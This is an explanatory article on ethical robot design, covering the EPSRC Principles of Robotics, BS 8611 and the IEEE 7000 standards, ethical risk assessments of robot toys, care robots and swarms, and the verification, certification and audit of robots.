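# Designing Robots Whose Ethical Behaviour Can Be Specified and Audited

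## What ethical robot design asks of an engineer

Ethical robot design is the part of robotics that studies the harm robots can do to people, society and the environment, and how designers can prevent it. It covers physical injury as well as harms that ordinary safety engineering leaves out, such as deception, loss of privacy and emotional dependence. Its practitioners try to write ethical demands as requirements, build them into the robot, and keep evidence that an outsider can check. Much of the method comes from standards bodies and a fairly small group of researchers, including Alan Winfield, professor of robot ethics at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory in England.

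A talking toy shows the kind of harm at issue. Researchers at Cambridge filmed 14 young children at London children's centres playing with Gabbo, a soft toy from Curio Interactive that converses using generative AI. According to the University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*, children hugged and kissed the toy and said they loved it. One early-years practitioner worried about a toy that "they think loves them back, but doesn't". Emily Goodacre, one of the researchers, said the children may simply have been using their imaginations. The study is too small to show how many of them believed the toy loved them. But Goodacre also noted that such toys often affirm their friendship with children who are only starting to learn what friendship is.

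None of this is a physical injury, so a safety engineer who checked the battery and the seams could still pass the toy. ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal care robots, would not help much. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), a paper by Winfield and colleagues, points out that the standard lists hazards such as battery charging and robot motion but no ethical hazards, and that it does not cover toys. The harm can also occur without a malfunction, because it comes from the friendliness that the makers of these toys advertise.

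A designer can still treat a child's mistaken belief as a hazard and try to reduce it. In *RoboTed*, Winfield and Winkle (2020) did this for an imaginary robot teddy bear. They rated the risk that the child believes the bear has feelings for her as "medium", the same as the risk that someone trips over it, and proposed a chatbot that avoids language suggesting feelings. That is a reasonable first attempt, but Gabbo shows why it is not enough. When a five-year-old told Gabbo "I love you", the toy answered with a reminder to keep to the guidelines. The answer claimed no feelings, yet the Cambridge researchers count it among the toy's inappropriate reactions, and they worry that a child may end up with comfort from neither the toy nor an adult.

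An engineer designing an AI toy needs a requirement more exact than "do not pretend to love the child", and a way to find out whether children are better off when the toy meets it. Mortimer (2026), in *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves*, reported that 52 British MPs and peers wanted AI chatbot toys off sale until proven safe. Nobody can prove that a toy is safe until someone has specified what a safe toy must and must not do.

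### Two meanings of "ethical robot"

An "ethical robot" can mean either a robot that people have designed responsibly or one that itself weighs ethical considerations when it chooses between actions. Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, distinguishes the two fields of study: "Robot ethics are ethics for humans. Machine ethics are ethics for robots."

The philosopher James Moor drew finer distinctions in 2006. His *ethical impact agent* is any machine whose use has ethical consequences. Winfield's example is a knife, which can be used for surgery or to stab someone. An *implicit ethical agent* is a machine designed to avoid unethical outcomes, like the blunt plastic knife on an airline meal tray. An *explicit ethical agent* can itself reason about right and wrong, and acts "from ethics, not merely according to ethics", as Philosophy Now's *Four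 Kinds of Ethical Robots* puts it. A *full ethical agent* can make moral judgements and justify them, and the only ones Winfield knows of are adult humans of sound mind.

*Machine Ethics* (Winfield, Michael and colleagues, 2019) argues that practically every robot or AI in real use has some ethical impact, and that designers should therefore make all of them implicit ethical agents. Every robotics company has that obligation now, while explicit ethics is still a research subject. The paper counts five experimental demonstrations of explicit ethics, all in the laboratory and with very limited ethics. In one, a robot watched a conversation between a patient and a healthcare adviser and intervened when, for example, the patient shouted. In July 2025 Winfield still knew of no explicitly ethical robot in real-world use. Robots that run on large language models are hard to place on Moor's scale,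 since they can produce ethical reasoning in words even where their builders wrote no ethical rule into them.

Some critics doubt that the laboratory robots should be called ethical. They say a robot that steps in to stop a person falling into a hole is only a "safety plus" machine, with a wider range of safe behaviour but nothing moral about it. Winfield and colleagues answer that a passer-by who did the same for a distracted child would have acted morally, because of the intention behind the act. They grant that robots have no intentions, but say that the robot embodies its designers' intentions. But if the intention belongs to the designer, a guard rail around the hole embodies it too, and what sets the robot apart is its mechanism. The dispute matters less to an engineer than it might seem, because the robot's builders have to specify and test the intervention whatever they call it.

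An engineer who builds an explicitly ethical robot has no less of a duty to design it responsibly. Winfield and Jirotka (2018), in *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence*, expect such robots to need more human oversight in operation because of the consequences when one makes the wrong ethical choice. Winfield (2018) goes further and questions whether building them is wise, and insists that designers must minimise the likelihood of ethical harm from every robot.

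### From five principles to published standards

In September 2010 two British research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council, held a meeting on robotics for people from technology, industry, the arts, law and the social sciences. The group wrote five rules, the EPSRC Principles of Robotics, which went online in 2011. Boden, Bryson and colleagues formally published them in *Principles of robotics* (2017).

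The drafters took Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as their point of departure and rejected them. A robot cannot know all the ways in which a human might come to harm, so it could not obey a law against allowing any. Their main objection, though, was that Asimov's laws treat robots as if they were people, when the humans who design and use robots must be the subjects of any law. Their own rules are for those humans. In paraphrase:

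1. Robots are tools with many uses. Nobody should design one only or mainly as a means of killing or injuring people, unless national security calls for it.
2. Responsibility lies with humans and never with the robot. People should design and operate robots to comply, as far as practicable, with existing law and fundamental rights, including privacy.
3. Robots are products. Their designers should use processes that assure safety and security.
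4. Robots are manufactured artefacts. Designers should not use deception to exploit vulnerable users, and a robot's machine nature should be transparent.
5. Every robot should have a person with legal responsibility for it, and others should be able to find out who that is.

The fourth rule bears most directly on a toy like Gabbo, and the drafters found it the hardest to word. They thought robot toys could give real comfort, for instance to people who cannot keep a pet, and they accepted that a robot may sometimes give an impression of intelligence. They worried that a manufacturer might get an attached family to spend more by claiming that the toy has needs or desires. Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, recalls striking agreement among the academics present that robots' charisma was the greatest moral hazard. However, under a strict reading, the rule may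 not cover a toy whose maker has no wish to exploit anyone. One remedy the drafters suggested, a public register of what each robot does, would inform the parent but not the three-year-old.

The second rule drew a different criticism. Boddington (2016) observed in *EPSRC principles of robotics* that if humans are responsible and robots are not, then using robots replaces responsible agents with non-responsible machines, and someone has to analyse the consequences. Suppose a care robot takes over a nurse's night rounds. The nurse could have answered for a missed check, but now responsibility lies somewhere among the manufacturer, the care home and whoever configured the robot. The rule assigns responsibility only to humans in general, so good records are needed to identify which people are responsible.

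According to the University of the West of England's *Robot ethics to ethical robots*, Winfield co-organised the 2010 meeting, and the principles prompted the working group that wrote the British standard BS 8611. The university wrote that account for a national research assessment and had an interest in claiming influence for its own professor. But the link is easy to confirm, since BS 8611 incorporates the principles and IEEE's *Alan F. Winfield* lists him as a member of the drafting group.

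The British Standards Institution (BSI) published BS 8611, a guide to the ethical design of robots, in April 2016. Winfield, in *Ethical standards in Robotics and AI*, calls it almost certainly the world's first explicit ethical standard in robotics. That edition, since withdrawn, centred on a list of 20 ethical hazards and risks, including deception and addiction, with advice on reducing each. DIN's *Robots and robotic devices* (2023) dates the current edition to 27 March 2023. BSI's *Robots and robotic devices* (2023) describes the changes as modest, consisting of editorial corrections and updates to a table and two clauses to help users identify ethical risks better. The guide now covers the control of a robot's design through its whole lifecycle and leaves safety itself to the safety standards.

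Also in April 2016, the standards arm of the IEEE, the international engineers' association, launched an initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems. Its committees produced a long discussion document, *Ethically Aligned Design*, and proposals for a family of standards numbered from 7000. Winfield was founding co-chair of the committee on general principles. He also led the proposal for a transparency standard and chaired the group that drafted it. The standard was published in 2021 as IEEE 7001. Winfield and Studley (2023) count six published standards in the family in *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI*. The others include IEEE 7000, a process for addressing ethical concerns during system design, and standards on data privacy, employers' use of data, the vocabulary of ethically driven robots and effects on human well-being.

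### Which standards a robot can conform to

BSI uses "standard" to mean a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognised body, that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Winfield and Studley divide technical standards into five types. The table below uses their classifications for the ISO standards and BS 8611, and lists the two IEEE standards under the types that match their contents.

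| Type | What it contains | Example | Can one conform to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | An explicit set of requirements | ISO 13482 (safety of personal care robots); IEEE 7001 (transparency) | Yes |
| Test method | A procedure that produces a test result | ISO/TR 23482-1 (safety tests for ISO 13482) | Yes |
| Practice | Instructions for performing operations | IEEE 7000 (design process) | Yes |
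| Guideline | Information or options, with no required course of action | BS 8611 (ethical design of robots) | No |
| Definition | An agreed terminology | ISO 8373 (robot vocabulary) | No |

Conformity to a standard is meaningful only if the standard contains a requirement that the product or its makers could fail to meet. BS 8611 lists deception as a hazard, but a toymaker who reads the entry, considers it and keeps the affectionate chatbot has breached nothing, so a "BS 8611 compliant" label would give a buyer very little information. IEEE 7001 was written to define measurable, testable levels of transparency for separate groups, such as users and accident investigators, so that an assessor can determine whether a robot reaches a given level.

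IEEE 7001 gains that precision by covering only one ethical concern, whether people can find out why a system did what it did. A robot could do very well on it and still be bad for the child who owns it. The guide covers many more concerns but has no definitive answer to any of them. It is still useful to an outsider if the design team writes down which hazards it considered and why it accepted the remaining risks, because a customer can then demand that document in a contract and have someone read it critically.

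### Verification, validation, certification and audit

*Verification* means checking that a system meets its specification. *Validation* means checking that the specified system is the right one for its users and purpose. Suppose the maker of a talking bear adopts two requirements: the bear never says that it has feelings, and when a child says she is sad, it suggests telling a grown-up. To verify the bear, testers would play it many children's remarks and count the failures. They would need recordings of real small children rather than typed sentences, because the bear might mishear speech. In the Cambridge study, Gabbo misheard a three-year-old who said "I'm sad" and replied that it was a happy little bot.

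To validate the requirements, someone has to watch children with the bear. It might pass every test and still leave them convinced that it loves them, because a child can infer affection from a warm voice and constant attention even if the bear says nothing about feelings. That failure would be a fault in the specification, so more testing against the same specification would never reveal it. The Cambridge researchers therefore urge manufacturers to test toys with children and consult safeguarding specialists before release.

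Machine learning makes verification harder. Winfield and Jirotka explain that the usual methods assume a system's behaviour will not change, so the test results are likely to become invalid if a robot keeps learning afterwards. Artificial neural networks are also difficult to verify because an examiner can hardly tell from their internal structure why they made a given decision. In 2018, Winfield and Jirotka thought research might solve the first problem but were more pessimistic about the second.

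*Certification* is written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. An *audit* is a systematic, independent examination of evidence against stated criteria. An audit can end with a list of faults and no certificate. It can examine the company's process as well as the robot, for example by checking whether the team assessed the hazards it says it assessed and repeated the tests after the last software update. Both certification and audits depend on earlier work by the engineers. If there are no written requirements or test records, an auditor can report little except that they are missing.

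### From principles to regulation

In Winfield and Jirotka's account, ethical principles lead to standards, and standards lead to regulation. For example, ISO 13482 turns the principle that a care robot must be safe into requirements. Engineers verify and validate the robot against those requirements, and a regulator can refuse to license a robot that does not meet them. Standards are voluntary unless a law requires them or a buyer writes them into a contract. Governments can therefore require conformity in public procurement contracts without passing a law.

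The chain from principles to standards to regulation is presented as a simplification, and its two links are not equally strong. The path from the EPSRC Principles to BS 8611 is a documented case of the first link. The clearest cases of the second come from physical safety, where regulators have long relied on standards, as with electrical wiring in buildings. For the talking toy, the chain stops before regulation. The fourth EPSRC rule supplies a principle about deception and BS 8611 names the hazard, but BS 8611 is a guide and contains no requirements for a regulator to enforce. Winfield and Jirotka list ten sets of principles for robotics and AI by the end of 2017, seven of them from that year, but found little evidence that companies had put them into practice.

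An engineer starts by looking for the robot's ethical hazards. The team then turns the values of the people affected into design requirements, and the requirements into rules of behaviour that a tool can check. Some teams add a component that predicts the harm an action may cause. Teams whose robots run on large AI models have to set and test rules for behaviour they did not program line by line. The robot must also be transparent to those who use, inspect or investigate it, and carry a recorder in case of an accident. Certifiers and regulators come last and can judge only what the earlier steps give them to examine.

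## Finding the ethical hazards of a robot

In an ethical risk assessment, a design team lists a robot's ethical hazards, judges the risk each one poses and assigns measures to reduce it. The team does this before anyone is harmed, so *Robot Accident Investigation* describes it as the counterpart of investigating an accident. Research ethics committees have long done something similar for experiments on people, as Winfield and Winkle acknowledge, but designers of intelligent machines adopted the method more recently. The main guide for robots is BS 8611. Many of the published examples come from Winfield and his co-authors, who advocate the method, and several involve robots that do not exist.

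### The steps of an assessment

Suppose a company is designing a home robot that reminds an elderly man to take his tablets. An assessment along the lines of BS 8611 would go roughly as follows.

1. Describe the robot and its use. The team writes down what the robot does, what it senses, who will use it and who else will be in the room. The description should cover foreseeable misuse, use by people without permission and the effect on the man if the robot fails.
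2. List the hazards. The team works through a list of known hazards and discusses them with the people the robot will affect. The man might start asking the robot about side effects, for instance, and believe whatever it answers.
3. Judge likelihood and severity. How often would he ask, and how badly could a wrong answer hurt him? BS 8611 accepts a judgement in words as well as one in numbers.
4. Choose measures. The best measure removes the hazard from the design, for example by making the robot unable to discuss medicines. If that is impracticable, the team adds a safeguard, such as passing the question to a pharmacist. A warning in the manual is the weakest option, because the man may never read it.
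5. Decide how to verify each measure. Testers could put several hundred medical questions to the robot and count the ones it should have refused but answered.
6. Repeat. The team goes through the assessment again when the design changes, after user trials, and when a new group of people starts using the robot.

BS 8611 openly borrows its sequence of steps and its order of preference among measures from ISO 12100, the international standard on risk assessment for machinery. *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017), an article on the trade site MachineBuilding.net, explains that BS 8611 refers designers to the principles of ISO 12100 for all hazards, including ethical ones. The guide also recommends reducing ethical risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", a familiar phrase in British safety law.

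The differences come from the kind of harm. Factories have decades of injury records from which to estimate how often a press crushes someone's hand, but nobody keeps comparable records of humiliation or misplaced affection. People can also disagree about whether a child who loves a toy has been harmed, while a crushed hand is plainly an injury. And an ethical hazard may be the feature that sells the robot, so the team cannot remove it without giving up the product.

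The two documents also define risk differently. In ISO 12100, risk combines the probability and severity of harm. BS 8611 defines ethical risk as a probability of harm that depends on how often and how severely people are exposed to the hazard. This definition does not explicitly include the severity of the resulting harm, so a team that follows the wording closely could rate likelihood alone, as the best-known worked example does.

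BS 8611 leaves physical safety to the safety standards, but most physical hazards count as ethical hazards too, because they cause fear and stress. Under the guide, even a perceived danger can be a harm, so a self-driving vehicle that passes very close to a pedestrian may harm them without touching them.

### The hazards in BS 8611

The core of the 2016 edition, a document of 28 pages, is a table of 20 ethical hazards in four groups.

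| Group | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Societal | Loss of trust; deception, intentional or not; anthropomorphisation (treating the robot as if it were human); loss of privacy and confidentiality; lack of respect for cultural diversity; robot addiction; loss of employment |
| Application | Misuse; use for an unsuitable purpose; dehumanisation of people in their dealings with robots; misplaced "trust" of a human by a robot; a self-learning system that exceeds its remit |
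| Commercial and financial | Appropriation of legal responsibility and authority; employment issues; unequal access; learning by robots with some autonomy; lack of informed consent; lack of informed command (unclear who controls the robot) |
| Environmental | Effects of the robots and appliances themselves; effects of their operation and application |

For each hazard, the guide gives the risk that follows from it, a mitigation, a comment and a way to verify or validate the mitigation. For a robot's misplaced trust in a human, the risk is malign or inadequate human control. The mitigation is a "model of appropriate human control", which the designer should check by software verification and expert guidance. The designer would still have to work out what such a model contains, which is most of the problem. The guide's other four methods of checking are user validation, economic and social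 assessment, legal assessment and compliance tests.

A design team can do much more about some hazards than others. For example, a toymaker can limit how long a child plays with a robot, but the maker of a delivery robot cannot decide on its own whether couriers keep their jobs. It can at least record that the question came up.

Robots that are identical when they leave the factory may later behave differently if they learn from their surroundings. The 2016 guide therefore recommends that designers and operators have a way to identify such changes in each robot. An assessment of the model as sold may no longer be accurate for a robot whose behaviour has changed.

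For the 2023 edition, BSI revised the table of hazards (Table 1), the ethical guidelines (Clause 5) and the advice on verification and validation (Clause 7). BSI's *BS 8611 Robots and robotic devices*, the proposal for the revision, explains that the responsible committee had been gathering data on new types of robot since 2016. It also warns that the listed mitigations may not be enough in every scenario. BSI wrote the 2016 edition for designers and managers, among others, and BSI's *BS 8611:2023* (2023) adds operators and systems integrators to the intended readership. That makes sense because some hazards, such as misuse, arise after the designer has finished.

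### RoboTED, a worked example

Winfield and Winkle's imaginary bear, RoboTED, is a simpler version of Teddy, the robot bear in Steven Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001). RoboTED learns its owner's face and name and turns towards her. It responds to hugs and tickles, sings songs, and tells stories that she can interrupt with questions. It has cameras for eyes and motorised limbs that let it shuffle and crawl. It connects over Wi-Fi to speech recognition and a chatbot in the cloud. Parents can also use the bear as a child minder, watching, listening and speaking through it remotely.

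Winfield and Winkle found 13 hazards and rated each high (H), medium (M) or low (L).

| Hazard | What could happen | Rating | Design change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripping | Someone falls over the crawling bear | M | Audible crawling sound |
| Battery overheating | The battery or charger catches fire | M | Lower-risk consumer rechargeable batteries |
| Addiction | The child plays obsessively and neglects her family | M | Explore a "needs to sleep now" function |
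| Deception | The child believes the bear has feelings for her | M | No language that suggests feelings |
| Over-trust by the child | She cannot tell whether her parents are listening | H | Notification and the parents' own voices in child-minder mode |
| Over-trust by parents | They come to rely on the bear as a child minder | H | Remove the child-minder function |
| Uncanny valley | The child fears a nearly lifelike robot | L | Cartoon voice; early trials with children |
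| Weak security | Hackers take over the sensors and controls | H | Strong encryption and password protection |
| Loss of privacy | Thieves obtain images and recordings of the child | M | Auditable, immediate deletion of personal data |
| Lack of transparency | Nobody can investigate an accident | H | Secure local data recorder |
| Unsustainable materials | Production has a high carbon cost | M | Sustainable materials, avoiding plastics |
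| Unrepairability | A small fault ends the toy's life | M | Replaceable parts, especially the battery |
| Unrecyclability | The toy ends up in landfill | M | Parts that are easy to recycle |

The child's confusion about the child-minder mode can hurt her in two ways. She may not realise that her parents are listening, and confide something to the bear that she would never tell them. Or she may think they are listening when they aren't, and tell the bear something she wants them to know but is too embarrassed to say to them. No ordinary safety check would find either problem, because both occur when the microphone, network and software all work as intended.

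Based on the assessment, Winfield and Winkle recommended removing the child-minder function. Removing it would also end the child's confusion about who is listening and make the notification unnecessary. A team that considers hazards one at a time can easily produce measures that overlap like this, or that conflict. For example, having the bear say it needs to sleep limits playing time, but it also suggests to the child that the bear gets tired, which conflicts with the rule against language that suggests feelings. The bear could avoid this by announcing the end of playtime instead.

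The data recorder creates a hazard of its own, because the toy then holds a recording of a child at home. But without the recorder, nobody could reconstruct what the bear did before a child came to physical or psychological harm. Winfield and Winkle limit the hazard by keeping the data inside the bear and storing only the most recent few hours.

The ratings describe likelihood only. Tripping over the bear and a battery fire are both rated medium, though a fire could kill the whole family. Winfield and Winkle cite the consequences of the risk as well as the risk itself when they explain why the child-minder function should be removed, so severity did affect their judgement, but the table doesn't show where. The table also lacks the verification column that BS 8611's own table has. The deletion of personal data is the only measure that someone is required to be able to audit.

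### Hazards missing from the list

A list of hazards written for all robots will leave out some that matter for a particular robot. BS 8611 did not include five of the 13 hazards identified for RoboTED, a robot toy: the uncanny valley, weak security, lack of transparency, difficulty of repair, and difficulty of recycling.

*Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) found more ethical hazards in Purrble, a plush toy animal that the company Sproutel developed to help children calm down. Purrble vibrates like a racing heart until the child soothes it, and then it purrs. Its software is little more than a counter that adds one point for a touch on the back and subtracts 20 when the toy is turned upside down. The team found no privacy or security risks because the toy on sale has no network connection and collects no data.

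Winfield and colleagues found that Purrble could cause the anxiety it is supposed to relieve if a child came to depend on it and the batteries ran out. Other children might also see the toy as a sign of mental health problems and bully its owner, and it might disturb family relations. These harms come from how people around the child react to the toy, and the team reports that it would not easily have found them using BS 8611 alone. They credit the mix of people on the team, whose eleven members had experience in fields including psychology, ethics, social robotics and AI. Two members had also published the research behind Purrble, which gave them inside knowledge of the toy but also a reason to view it favourably.

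Another way to find indirect effects is to start from the people instead of the robot. The Ethics Canvas is a one-page worksheet with nine boxes, which researchers at Trinity College Dublin adapted from a business-planning tool. Two boxes are for the individuals and groups affected, six for the ways the technology might change their lives or fail them, and one for responses. *Informing the Design of HRI Systems through Use of the Ethics Canvas* (McGinn, 2020) applies it to a plan for a robot called Stevie to host games such as bingo in an American retirement community. Engineers without formal ethics training did most of the analysis. They noted that residents might miss appointments, that activities staff might feel a machine was replacing them, and that many front-line workers came from minorities and might be especially vulnerable. They proposed workshops with everyone concerned, a gradual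 introduction and a robot that was only partly autonomous.

A team can also use the canvas together with BS 8611. McGinn, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical assessment of a hospital disinfection robot*, did so for a robot about to start work in the radiology department of a European hospital. With the canvas, they found 49 ways the robot was likely to affect people and 11 ways its failure or misuse could affect the service, and from these they derived eight measures. They then used BS 8611 and identified nine risks with a high likelihood and another eight measures. The two tools seem to reveal different problems, but the team used BS 8611 second, and a second session with any tool might have added something.

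### Guide words

Both BS 8611 and the canvas rely on a team to imagine how things might go wrong. Chemical engineers have a more systematic technique, the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. They take each part of a plant and ask what would happen with more flow than intended, less flow, or flow in the wrong direction. EHAZOP, which researchers in Hertfordshire and Belfast introduced in 2024, adapts these questions to a robot and its user's expectations.

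*X-HAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2025) gives eight guide words: MORE, LESS, EARLY, LATE, OPPOSITE, DIFFERENT, IN ADDITION and NEVER. A group applies each word to the robot's functions, physical design and degree of autonomy, skipping combinations that make no sense. For example, a robot might monitor its user, conclude that she is lonely and offer to set up a video call with a relative. For MORE, the group would ask what happens if the robot offers calls more often than she expects. She might feel nagged, or her son might stop answering. For NEVER, the group would consider an evening when she was relying on the robot to notice that she was lonely and it did not.

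In the first trial, five university researchers, with backgrounds from architecture to robotics, applied the method to ARI, a humanoid social robot with a touchscreen. The trial took place in a house that the University of Hertfordshire uses for robot research. The researchers considered three functions: reminding someone to take medication, offering a video call, and coaching someone through stretching exercises.

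After a later half-day workshop at a school, Menon and colleagues asked participants to rate, from 0 to 5, whether any of the hazards they had found would have gone unnoticed without EHAZOP. The ratings can only be guesses, because participants cannot know what they would have found without the guide words. A better test would be to have a second group analyse the same robot without the guide words, then compare the two groups' lists of hazards.

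Many of the hazards that Menon and colleagues report from EHAZOP share their names with hazards in BS 8611, such as deception, loss of trust and robot addiction, but the workshops made them specific. The entry for deception, for example, is a user who believes that the robot is monitoring her when it is not. A robot that coaches its user through stretching exercises could leave him unable to recognise for himself when his body needs to move. A designer can act on descriptions like these more easily than on the word "deception" alone, for instance by adding a light that shows when monitoring is off.

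### Assessing a swarm

A robot swarm has no central controller. Each robot acts on what it senses nearby, and sometimes on messages from its neighbours, and the swarm's behaviour emerges from these local decisions. Engineers want this emergent behaviour in a swarm, although they would treat it as a bug in most machines. An inspector who examines one robot may therefore learn little about what a thousand will do together.

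*On the ethical governance of swarm robotic systems in the real world* (Winfield, Swana and colleagues, 2025) uses BS 8611:2023 to assess four fictional swarms, because the team knew of no commercial swarm in use. The first is a group of small robots that deliver parcels and pastries around a neighbourhood. The second is a group of 30 large drones that look for forest fires over California and put them out. The third is a fleet of floating pollution sensors. The fourth is a swarm of nanorobots that a doctor injects into a patient to watch for cancer and attack it.

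The procedure needed no change, but the guide lacked a second level, because the team has to look for hazards in the individual robot and then again in the swarm. A courier robot that stops for pedestrians may be safe on its own, but 50 of them could gather outside a hospital and block the entrance. The designers would have to change the rules by which the robots space themselves out, since better brakes would not help. A single nanorobot could probably do no noticeable damage, so almost all the physical risk comes from trillions of them acting together.

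Other hazards come from the application. The fire drones might put out a barbecue or a controlled burn, and Winfield and colleagues rate the risk of extinguishing a fire without consent as high. They propose requiring a human decision before the drones attack a fire. They also rate the risk that somebody uses the drones for war as high, but propose only a separate assessment of that use. That assessment would do little to stop a buyer who did not care about its result.

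The swarm assessments outline the main issues, and the team does not present them as thorough. There is no real swarm to compare them with, so nobody yet knows which hazards are missing from them.

### Whether another team would find the same hazards

Giving the same robot to several independent teams and comparing their lists would test how much the results depend on the team. The closest example is the second EHAZOP workshop, which Menon and colleagues held with 13 pupils aged 13 to 17 at a girls' school in Hatfield. The pupils considered the same three functions as the researchers in the first trial, but for Pepper, a smaller humanoid robot. Because both the robot and the participants changed, comparing the two lists cannot isolate the effect of the team.

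Comparing the two toy assessments gives a rougher check, and the result is not reassuring. The 2022 team reprinted the RoboTED table with its 13 hazards and their ratings unchanged. In the same paper, they found that Purrble poses a hygiene risk because children share it and nobody can wash its fur. RoboTED also has fur, and children would presumably share it, but its table doesn't list a hygiene risk. The team credits the Covid-19 pandemic with drawing attention to that risk.

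The treatment of deception is odder. RoboTED gets a medium rating for deception because a child may believe it has feelings. Purrble's makers present it to children as a vulnerable creature that is often anxious, and the toy works because children project emotions onto it. Yet the paper does not list deception among Purrble's hazards. The closest hazard it lists, which the team rates as low, is that a child may feel responsible for the toy. There may be a good reason for the difference, such as Purrble's inability to speak, but the paper does not give one.

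Defenders of ethical risk assessment concede much of this. Winfield and colleagues say that the process is subjective, may not expose every risk, and works only if the team thinks critically and creatively about what could go wrong. They therefore want designers to involve users of different ages, genders and ethnic backgrounds, to take advice from psychologists or social scientists, and to repeat the assessment throughout the product's life. Menon and colleagues go further and see some disagreement between groups as useful, because the same robot poses different hazards to different people. Someone who has often been harmed by new technology may see a danger that a roboticist would not.

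People can only find hazards in a robot they understand, and specifications are hard for outsiders to understand. Menon and colleagues therefore devised a companion method, CHAZOP, which uses guide words to improve written descriptions and stories about a robot. Writers in Belfast found it helpful, but they tried it on their own fiction, so their experience is little evidence of whether it would help a care-home resident understand a robot.

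These are good replies for a designer, who gains from every additional hazard found. An auditor has the harder job of judging whether the list is complete enough, and no method described here can establish that. An auditor can still check whether the team went through all of BS 8611's hazards, whom it consulted and what it did about each entry. Even these limited checks would have led an auditor to ask why Purrble's table has no entry for deception.

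### Putting a probability on deception

BS 8611 defines ethical risk as a probability, but the published assessments rate it as low, medium or high (L, M or H). Winfield and colleagues explain that there are no agreed measures for hazards such as over-trust, the uncanny valley or a child's dependency on a toy. They rate the risk that Purrble disturbs family relationships as "L/M/H" because the level depends on the family, which is honest but gives the designer no guidance.

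To measure the probability of deception, researchers would first need to define it, for example as the share of four-year-olds who say, after a month with the bear, that it loves them. They could measure that share by interviewing a few hundred families, though the interviews would need care because young children do not always separate pretending from believing. But this belief does not necessarily harm a child, so the researchers would also have to find out how often it leads to distress or weaker friendships. That might take years, and by then the toy would be off the market.

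The likelihood of harm also varies from person to person. Winfield and colleagues note that cultural and individual differences may lower the risk for some people, so a single letter rating for all users can be wrong for many of them. A robot that an only child with few friends treats as a companion may be just a toy to another child.

Rough ratings seem adequate for setting priorities, which does not require exact probabilities. Safety engineers also use rough categories where they lack data, and a rating of "high" for over-trust led Winfield and Winkle to recommend removing a function. But the ratings are a poor basis for claiming that a robot is acceptable. "Medium" for deception does not correspond to a known proportion of children harmed, and a company could change it to "low" without anyone being able to prove the company wrong. An assessor would do better to ask for the evidence behind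 each rating, such as user trials, than to count how many are low.

### Who accepts the remaining risk

Measures seldom remove a risk entirely, so someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. BS 8611's rule of thumb is that the ethical risk of a robot should be no higher than the risk of a human operator performing the same action. A team can apply this test to the robot that reminds a man to take his tablets by comparing it with a visiting carer, but it is hard to know which human to compare RoboTED with.

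The other criterion, that risks be as low as reasonably practicable, depends on who decides what is reasonable. Under a voluntary guide, this will usually be the company, which also pays for the measures and so has an incentive to find the remaining risk acceptable. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that adopting every measure might make a toy harder to sell, and they leave open whether the company could still earn an adequate return. They add that lower sales may not be bad if the product is unethical, and mention My Friend Cayla, a talking doll that Germany banned over privacy.

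Values can also conflict. A care robot that keeps its observations private may fail to report that its user has stopped eating. The 2016 edition of BS 8611 covers both privacy and responsibility for people's welfare, but gives little guidance on how to choose between them. It recommends engaging with the public, without much detail on how to do so or how much weight to give the public's views.

The swarm paper contains the fullest proposal for having people outside the company make this decision. Before any design work starts, the developers present their idea to a group that might include local residents, council officers, regulators and environmental organisations. The group can reject the idea. Members of the group then help with the ethical risk assessment and return after testing to check that the designers have carried out its recommendations. They also check that the design still offers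 the promised benefits, because a team preoccupied with risks may neglect the robot's purpose. Once the swarm is running, a governance board with an independent chair can demand changes to its operation. The board monitors the swarm closely during a probationary period and after a serious accident.

This proposal is untested. It would suit a city deciding whether to allow courier robots on its pavements, where the council could refuse permission. It is less clear who would convene such a group for a robot teddy bear, or why a toymaker would give outsiders a veto.

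Publishing the risk assessment is a cheaper safeguard. In 2018 Winfield argued that ethical companies should assess the ethical risks of all new products, act on the findings and ideally publish case studies of how they did it. The company would still decide which risks to accept, but parents, journalists and competitors could read its reasons and notice missing hazards, as readers of the published tables for RoboTED and Purrble can.

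## Turning human values into design requirements

A hazard list identifies what might go wrong, such as loss of privacy, but engineers build from requirements, which specify what the robot must do and how well. To turn this hazard into a requirement, someone has to decide what privacy means for the people around the robot and how much of it is enough. The requirement could be "The camera is off unless the robot is moving a patient", which a tester can check. A hazard list also covers only what to avoid, and a lifting robot could avoid most hazards by never moving. Some design methods therefore start from values, the things people consider good or important, such as privacy or independence.

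### The PfleKoRo nursing robot

The German project PfleKoRo is developing a robot that helps nurses turn and hold bedridden patients. The team started from hazards, using BS 8611 early in the work to find ethical risks and derive requirements from them (Nielsen, Langensiepen et al., 2022, *Implementing ethical aspects in the development of a robotic system*).

The team collected risks from the literature and then consulted the people the robot would affect. Sixteen nurses joined three two-hour online focus groups, where they discussed what good care involves and then how the robot might affect people's esteem, relationships, privacy and self-determination. Four intensive-care patients and four relatives gave individual interviews of 13 to 26 minutes, which included one open question about the robot's possible negative consequences. The team sorted the concerns under dignity, autonomy, privacy,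 relationships and safety, and put the rest under organisational matters.

At the end, each nurse could name up to three issues as most important. There were ten mentions of safety, eight of the effort of using the robot, five of its frightening appearance, and four of patients losing abilities they still had. Nurses feared that the robot might break a bone if a patient's muscles resisted, or turn someone over without noticing a wound that a colleague would have pointed out. Some also worried that their employer would look at the recordings.

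The patients raised few concerns. One disliked the idea of a "soulless being" moving people, while another remarked that a robot is never in a bad mood. However, six of the eight patients and relatives brought up staffing, especially the fear that a robot would replace nurses. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that the short interviews left little room for ethical questions, so the patients may have had objections they did not raise.

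Privacy got only one mention in the nurses' vote, but the patients had no vote, and the robot's cameras might capture their intimate areas. The team kept privacy among its requirements, partly because it is a legal obligation.

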